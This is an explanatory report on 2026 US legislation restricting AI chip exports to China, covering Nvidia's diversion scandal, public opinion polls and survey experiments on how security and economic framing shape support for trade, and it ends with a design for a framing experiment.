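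Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill without comparable chip limits, so both depended on negotiations over the final defence bill. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Scott became the last leader to approve adding them and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, to that bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Both chambers still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

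### Why Nvidia lost in 2026

Security framing alone can't explain the change, because opponents of chip sales used the same language in 2025 and lost. Senator Pete Ricketts, for example, called denying Beijing the best AI chips "essential to our national security" the day after Bloomberg reported that the GAIN AI Act was about to be dropped.

New facts about diversion may explain more. Congress already knew that smugglers were taking chips to China, but the latest disclosures raised doubts about Nvidia's assurances. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, five months before Huang said the company had found no diversion. He testified that he learned of the listing only later and could not remember when. The January 2026 rule relies on exporters to certify the terms of their sales, so Congress has a practical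 reason to care whether Nvidia's checks are reliable.

The scandal clearly added urgency to bills that were already advancing. Owen Tedford of Beacon Research, a consultancy, saw a marked increase in their momentum, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. But Mast's committee had approved his bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite Sacks's opposition, and Banks had announced his bill's progress in the Senate four months before Huang resigned. Leaders also added the MATCH Act, which mainly affects toolmakers such as ASML that have no connection to the scandal.

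Two other changes probably helped. In 2025 the White House supported Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have put new conditions on chips that Trump was willing to sell. Banks's new bill mainly bans chips that Trump already refuses to sell, so Republicans can vote for it without opposing him. Republicans also lose control of both chambers in January 2027, and The Business Times points out that this gives them a reason to settle the terms now. The scandal may therefore have affected the timing of Congress's action more than its members' beliefs.

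Voting records cannot settle the question. The Senate approved the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of a much larger defence bill, but negotiators removed it, and later added this year's bills, in private. The 42 to 2 vote shows broad support in one committee before the scandal, but those members have not voted on the same text since. A vote for the final defence bill will reveal little, because that bill also contains a pay rise for the armed forces.

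A bill that Meeks introduced in December 2025 would ban H200 sales to China altogether. A vote on it would force Republicans to choose between Trump's policy and a stricter one, but Mast's committee had not taken it up by late January 2026. Meeks plans to hold more hearings on Nvidia when Democrats take over the House, and he could then press for a vote on his bill.

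## What the public thinks, and whether framing changes it

In two 2026 polls, most American voters wanted limits on AI chip sales. The organisations behind the polls want limits too, and the size of the majority depends on which answers the polls offered. When another pollster let people stay neutral on restricting China's access to technology, almost half did. Finding out whether framing changes anyone's mind takes an experiment, because every respondent to polls like these gets the same question.

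### What the pollsters asked

American Compass, which wants a complete ban on AI chip sales to China, worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 1,000 registered voters from 1 to 5 May 2026. Respondents were told that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips. They then read an argument that selling would make American companies the leaders in the Chinese market and give the United States a strategic advantage. The argument for a ban was that it would preserve the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. After choosing a side, respondents were offered the compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best.

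In the end, 58% wanted to sell China no AI chips, 33% would sell only the older ones and 9% would sell the best. Support for a complete ban was 67% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats. It was 39% among people born from 1997 to 2006, but the survey included just 122 of them, so that figure could easily be wrong by nine points.

Both arguments in the question are about gaining an advantage over China. Neither involves free trade, jobs or a company's right to choose its customers, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh security against free markets. The wording also slightly favours a ban. It includes a rebuttal to the argument for selling, that China would never let an American company win, but no rebuttal to the argument for a ban. The question also has no "not sure" option.

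The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) report an online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that also favours controls, asked which goal should have priority for advanced AI chips and technology. Of the respondents, 64% chose "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", 25% chose "Helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets", and 11% were not sure.

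The words "when needed" limit the answer to restrictions that are justified, so someone who thinks security hardly ever requires one could still choose it. Even Huang, who accepts some limits on sales, might choose it. The question also doesn't mention China or any particular chip, so the responses can't show whether voters think the H200 needs restricting.

By the time people reached that question, they had already read about three bills to tighten controls.

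| Bill | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| MATCH Act | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Chip Security Act | 60% | 15% | 24% |

The survey described each bill in a sentence, without mentioning any costs or objections. It then asked whether AI policy should put more weight on keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" or on helping American companies innovate, and 67% chose keeping it from enemies. The question about chip sales came next, when security was probably on people's minds.

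In *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), AI Policy Institute director Daniel Colson says that voters "consistently place security first" when it competes with commercial innovation. The poll supports this for the wording it used. The institute could have tested how much the wording mattered by leaving out the phrase "when needed" for a random half of the sample.

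Both polls came months before Huang resigned, so they can't show whether the Megaspeed scandal changed opinion. The simplest check would be to repeat the American Compass question word for word.

### When people can stay neutral

Many more people gave a neutral answer in Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025). From 9 to 15 April 2025, the survey company asked 1,000 American adults whether they approved of policies that "restrict China’s access to critical technologies, such as AI". Of those surveyed, 40% approved, 17% disapproved and 44% chose the neutral option.

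Among people who took a side, the Verasight and AI Policy Institute results are very close:

Verasight: 40 ÷ (40 + 17) ≈ 70% for restrictions

AI Policy Institute: 64 ÷ (64 + 25) ≈ 72% for restrictions

The match may be partly luck, because the two surveys used different questions and were 14 months apart. Likely voters also tend to follow politics more closely than adults in general. But the match suggests that most of the difference between 40% and 64% comes from how many people took a side. "Neutral" is also an easier answer than "not sure", which sounds like admitting ignorance.

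The Verasight result suggests that many voters have hardly thought about chip exports, which would make their opinions easier to change through framing. A politician who reads only the 2026 polls could mistake those opinions for firm ones.

### A ban on chips and a deal with China

Voters in the American Compass survey were much friendlier to trade with China in general than to chip sales. Trump was due to visit Beijing the following week, and 66% wanted him to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation. Only 12% wanted a hard line to further separate the two economies. Since 58% wanted a complete chip ban, at least 24% must have wanted both a ban and more cooperation (58 + 66 − 100 = 24).

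This wording was also slanted, because "a deal" sounds more attractive than "a hard line". But the slant worked against the position of the sponsor, American Compass, which favours separating the two economies. Even among the 39% of voters it classed as China hawks, 55% wanted cooperation and 24% wanted separation.

The two answers are consistent if people see chips as an exception to free trade. In a July 2025 survey, Americans remained largely positive about international trade, though Republicans also wanted trade barriers (Dong and Friedhoff 2025). An older article, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Free Trade with Exceptions*, also found that people supported free trade in the abstract while supporting particular subsidies and tariffs.

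Many voters also accept the idea behind the security externality, at least when a pollster explains it. American Compass asked whether Americans can do business with China's private companies while avoiding its military. About 70% chose the answer that the Communist Party controls both, so helping one can also help the other.

During the Cold War, too, Americans distrusted a rival but wanted to trade with it. *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?* (Bulman 2022) reports that they favoured more trade with the Soviet Union by two to one in the 1950s and by six to one in the 1970s. In a 2019 survey cited in the paper, 64% thought that trade with China strengthened American national security. So voters who worry about China may want more trade if they expect it to prevent a war, or less if they expect it to strengthen China's army.

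### Doubting a policy and still backing it

Critics of the controls can cite Verasight's *Two-thirds of Americans say U.S. tech sanctions are ineffective or counterproductive* (2025), from the same April 2025 survey. Respondents were asked how successful American sanctions would be in stopping the targeted organisations "from developing their own technology and alleviating the national security concerns".

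| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very effective | 8% |
| Slightly effective | 28% |
| Not effective | 35% |
| Slightly counterproductive | 19% |
| Completely counterproductive | 10% |

The headline figure of 65% combines the last three answers, including "not effective", the middle of the scale, which fits people who think sanctions make no difference either way. Only 29% said that sanctions encourage their targets to develop technology, the claim closest to the backfire argument. A defender of the controls could use the same answers to say that 71% of Americans do not think sanctions are counterproductive.

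The question also sets a high standard, because a sanction that delays a rival by five years would not count as stopping it. It asks about technology sanctions in general, without mentioning China or AI chips. It begins with "That being said", so respondents had apparently just read something that could have influenced them.

The two Verasight results don't establish that Americans support restrictions they don't believe in, because the totals don't show how many people hold both views. With 40% approving of restrictions and 65% doubting that sanctions work, the overlap could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%.

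Still, the two views are compatible, because a voter could think it worthwhile to delay China by a few years even if they expect it to get good chips eventually.

Other voters may object to helping the Chinese government at all, regardless of the effect. American Compass asked people who opposed at least some chip exports which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is especially dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government and that the United States should do everything it can to deny such a government access. Fewer than a fifth chose the argument about a race for AI leadership. Evidence that Huawei is growing faster probably wouldn't persuade people who object on principle.

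### What happens when researchers change the wording

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a question. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording. Several studies have used this method to compare economic and security considerations in trade, but none of those described here asked about exporting AI chips to China.

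Carnegie and Gaikwad (2022), in *Public Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade*, described a possible trading partner to 1,208 people. They randomly varied whether the country was an ally or an adversary, whether trade would benefit its military, and whether trade would help peace. Support for trade was 58% for an ally and 39% for an adversary.

A benefit to the other country's military reduced support by 18 points if the country was an adversary, but by only four points, which could be chance, if it was an ally. People objected to a stronger foreign military mainly when it might be used against them, much as the theory of security externalities predicts.

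But the prospect of peace had an even larger effect. The published estimates imply the following levels of support for each combination:

| What people read about the effects of trade | Partner is an ally | Partner is an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither military benefit nor help for peace | 47% | 31% |
| Military benefit only | 40% | 15% |
| Help for peace only | 74% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 46% |

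Each figure comes from only about 150 people and could be off by about eight points. Even so, trade that both strengthened an adversary's army and helped peace was clearly more popular than trade that did neither.

Advocates of chip sales rarely argue that trade helps peace, except to say that sales could make a war over Taiwan less likely. The experiment suggests that this argument could persuade many people if they believed it. But participants were told, as a fact about the country, that trade would help peace, while opponents in a real debate would dispute that claim.

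Carnegie and Gaikwad also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between two trade agreements whose features varied at random.

| Feature of the agreement | Compared with | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is an adversary | An ally | −27 points |
| Trade enlarges the partner's military a lot | No change | −17 points |
| Trade enlarges the partner's military a little | No change | −4 points |
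| Trade makes conflict much less likely | No change | +18 points |
| Trade hurts the US economy a little | Helps it a little | −27 points |

In the experiment, slight harm to the American economy put people off trade as much as learning that the partner was an adversary. How much the partner's military would gain also mattered a great deal. In the chip debate, nobody knows how large that gain would be. These results suggest that if voters believed H200s would help China's military only a little, few would object on that ground alone. But the experiment concerned trade in general with an unnamed country, and people might react differently to a single product that they associate with weapons.

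### Jobs, growth and rivals

*Economics, security, and individual-level preferences for trade agreements* (DiGiuseppe and Kleinberg, 2018) reports an earlier conjoint experiment that tested whether security concerns make people care less about economic benefits. In July 2016, DiGiuseppe and Kleinberg recruited 2,512 Americans through a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant chose one trade agreement from each of five pairs. One group read only about the economic effects and basic facts about the partner, such as whether it was a democracy. A second group also read about the partner's relations with the United States, and a third about the agreement's effect on American influence in the world.

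People were 20 points less likely to choose an agreement with a military rival than one with a neutral country, but only three points more likely to choose one with an ally. They were 14 points less likely to choose an agreement if it reduced American influence, but not measurably more likely to choose one that increased it. Bad news about security therefore affected people's choices much more than good news. If the same is true of chips, Huang would do better to warn that a ban gives up American leadership than to promise that sales will extend it.

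Learning that the partner was a rival also reduced the appeal of economic growth by about 40%. In the group that read no security information, an agreement that promised some growth gained 17 points. The appeal of new jobs did not fall significantly. Nvidia might therefore persuade more people by talking about American jobs than about growth, although its most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

The researchers also expected people to object when an agreement made a rival richer, but found no significant effect. Yet people in Carnegie and Gaikwad's experiments objected strongly when they read that trade would strengthen an adversary's military. Most people probably don't work out for themselves that a richer rival can afford a larger army, but do object once someone tells them. If so, politicians who spell out the military use of chips give voters a reason many would not have thought of.

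Parallel experiments in the United States and China support the idea that people in a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than people in a rising one, because they worry that the other side gains more (Schweinberger 2022). An American who thinks China is catching up may therefore dislike a chip sale even if it benefits both countries.

### When security worries increase support for trade

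Bulman's study of the US–China trade war found that fear of China can also make people want fewer trade barriers. He used two surveys from the early 2020s, one of a nationally representative sample of 1,016 Americans and one of 1,015 people recruited online. In the online survey, people who feared a war with China, or who thought a new Cold War had begun, were more likely to say they had turned against Trump's 2018 tariffs.

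This is a correlation, and it relies on people remembering what they thought more than three years earlier. But Bulman also ran an experiment in which a randomly chosen group read that countries that trade more are less likely to go to war, while the rest read nothing. The message reduced support for the tariffs overall but had no effect on people who were already worried about security. Bulman thinks this group had already reached the same conclusion on their own.

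Tariffs are a poor stand-in for chip controls because they mostly restrict what Americans buy from China. Importing Chinese furniture earns China money, but it doesn't give the Chinese army a new tool. The experiment also compared an argument for trade with no argument, whereas people following the chip debate would usually also hear a reply about China's military.

People also sometimes treat economic harm as a security threat. In *When is international trade a security threat?*, Park and Kinne (2026) asked Americans whether hypothetical trading relationships threatened national security. The descriptions varied the partner's military and economic strength, how far it agreed with American foreign policy, and how the trade would affect the American economy. Harm to the economy as a whole had the strongest effect on people's answers.

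So an economic argument about chips may also work as a security argument. When Huang warns that a ban would weaken an important American industry, or American Compass warns that chips could go the way of solar panels, some listeners may hear a threat to the country. The study doesn't show which warning people would find more convincing, and people who see trade as a threat don't necessarily want to ban it.

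The research most relevant to chips comes from Taiwan. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, studied attitudes to the island's chip industry and found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. Americans might react the same way, but Taiwan is under direct military threat from China, and its economy depends far more on chips.

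### How Chinese citizens respond

American restrictions can also change opinion in China. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports on three online experiments conducted there between 2019 and 2021, with around 3,000 people in each. Participants rated whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some first read a reminder that the United States had increased its own barriers.

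| Survey | Fall in average support for open trade | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | About 0.7 points | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | About 0.7 points | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | About 0.9 points | 52% and 70% |

(The middle row uses the version of the reminder that said American barriers had risen against all major trading partners.)

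Between the first two surveys, the United States sharply raised its tariffs on Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List. Average support for open trade fell by about two points, even among people who saw no reminder. That is nearly three times the effect of reading a sentence in a survey. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the effect of the Huawei decision can't be separated from that of the tariffs.

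Steinberg and Tan estimate that a wish to punish the United States with higher barriers against its goods explains only about 9% of the effect. People mostly became less enthusiastic about trade in general. They also asked about technology in the first two surveys, and people who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign companies.

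These experiments with the Chinese public give the backfire argument some support. If controls make self-reliance more popular, Beijing can more easily ask companies and consumers to put up with worse chips. But the participants were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen, and the experiments measured their opinions immediately after they read the reminder. It is also unclear how much public opinion affects chip policy.

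### The experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test comparing free-market and security arguments about AI chip exports. Kim's *When Do Citizens Support Industrial Policy?*, a project at Ohio State University listed for 2026 to 2028, will look at framing and public support for the CHIPS Act. But people who support that law's subsidies for American factories may either favour or oppose restrictions on chip exports.

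A good test would have to separate the type of argument from the side it supports. If one group read a free-market case for selling chips and another read a security case for banning them, their answers would probably differ. But nobody could tell whether the difference came from talking about security or from arguing for a ban. The researchers would need both types of argument on both sides:

| | Economic argument | Security argument |
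|---|---|---|
| For selling H200s to China | Sales pay for American jobs and research | Sales keep China reliant on American technology |
| Against selling H200s to China | American companies need the same chips | The chips could strengthen China's military |

Four groups would each read one of these arguments, all about the same length and without a politician's name. A fifth group would read none. Everyone would then answer the same question, with a neutral option, about whether the government should license H200 sales to China. If support for sales were higher after the security argument for selling than after the economic one, the framing would have made a difference.

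The survey would have to be much larger than an ordinary poll. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need approximately:

people per group = 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ (difference)²

A survey with five groups would need 1,568 people per group, or 7,840 in all, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between groups. A typical poll of 1,000 people, split into five groups of 200, could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more.

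The researchers should also ask the same people again a few weeks later, because the effect of a framing may be gone by the time of an election. Some groups should read arguments from both sides, as voters do when they follow the news. If the arguments cancelled each other out, framing would probably matter less in a public debate over chips than in a survey.
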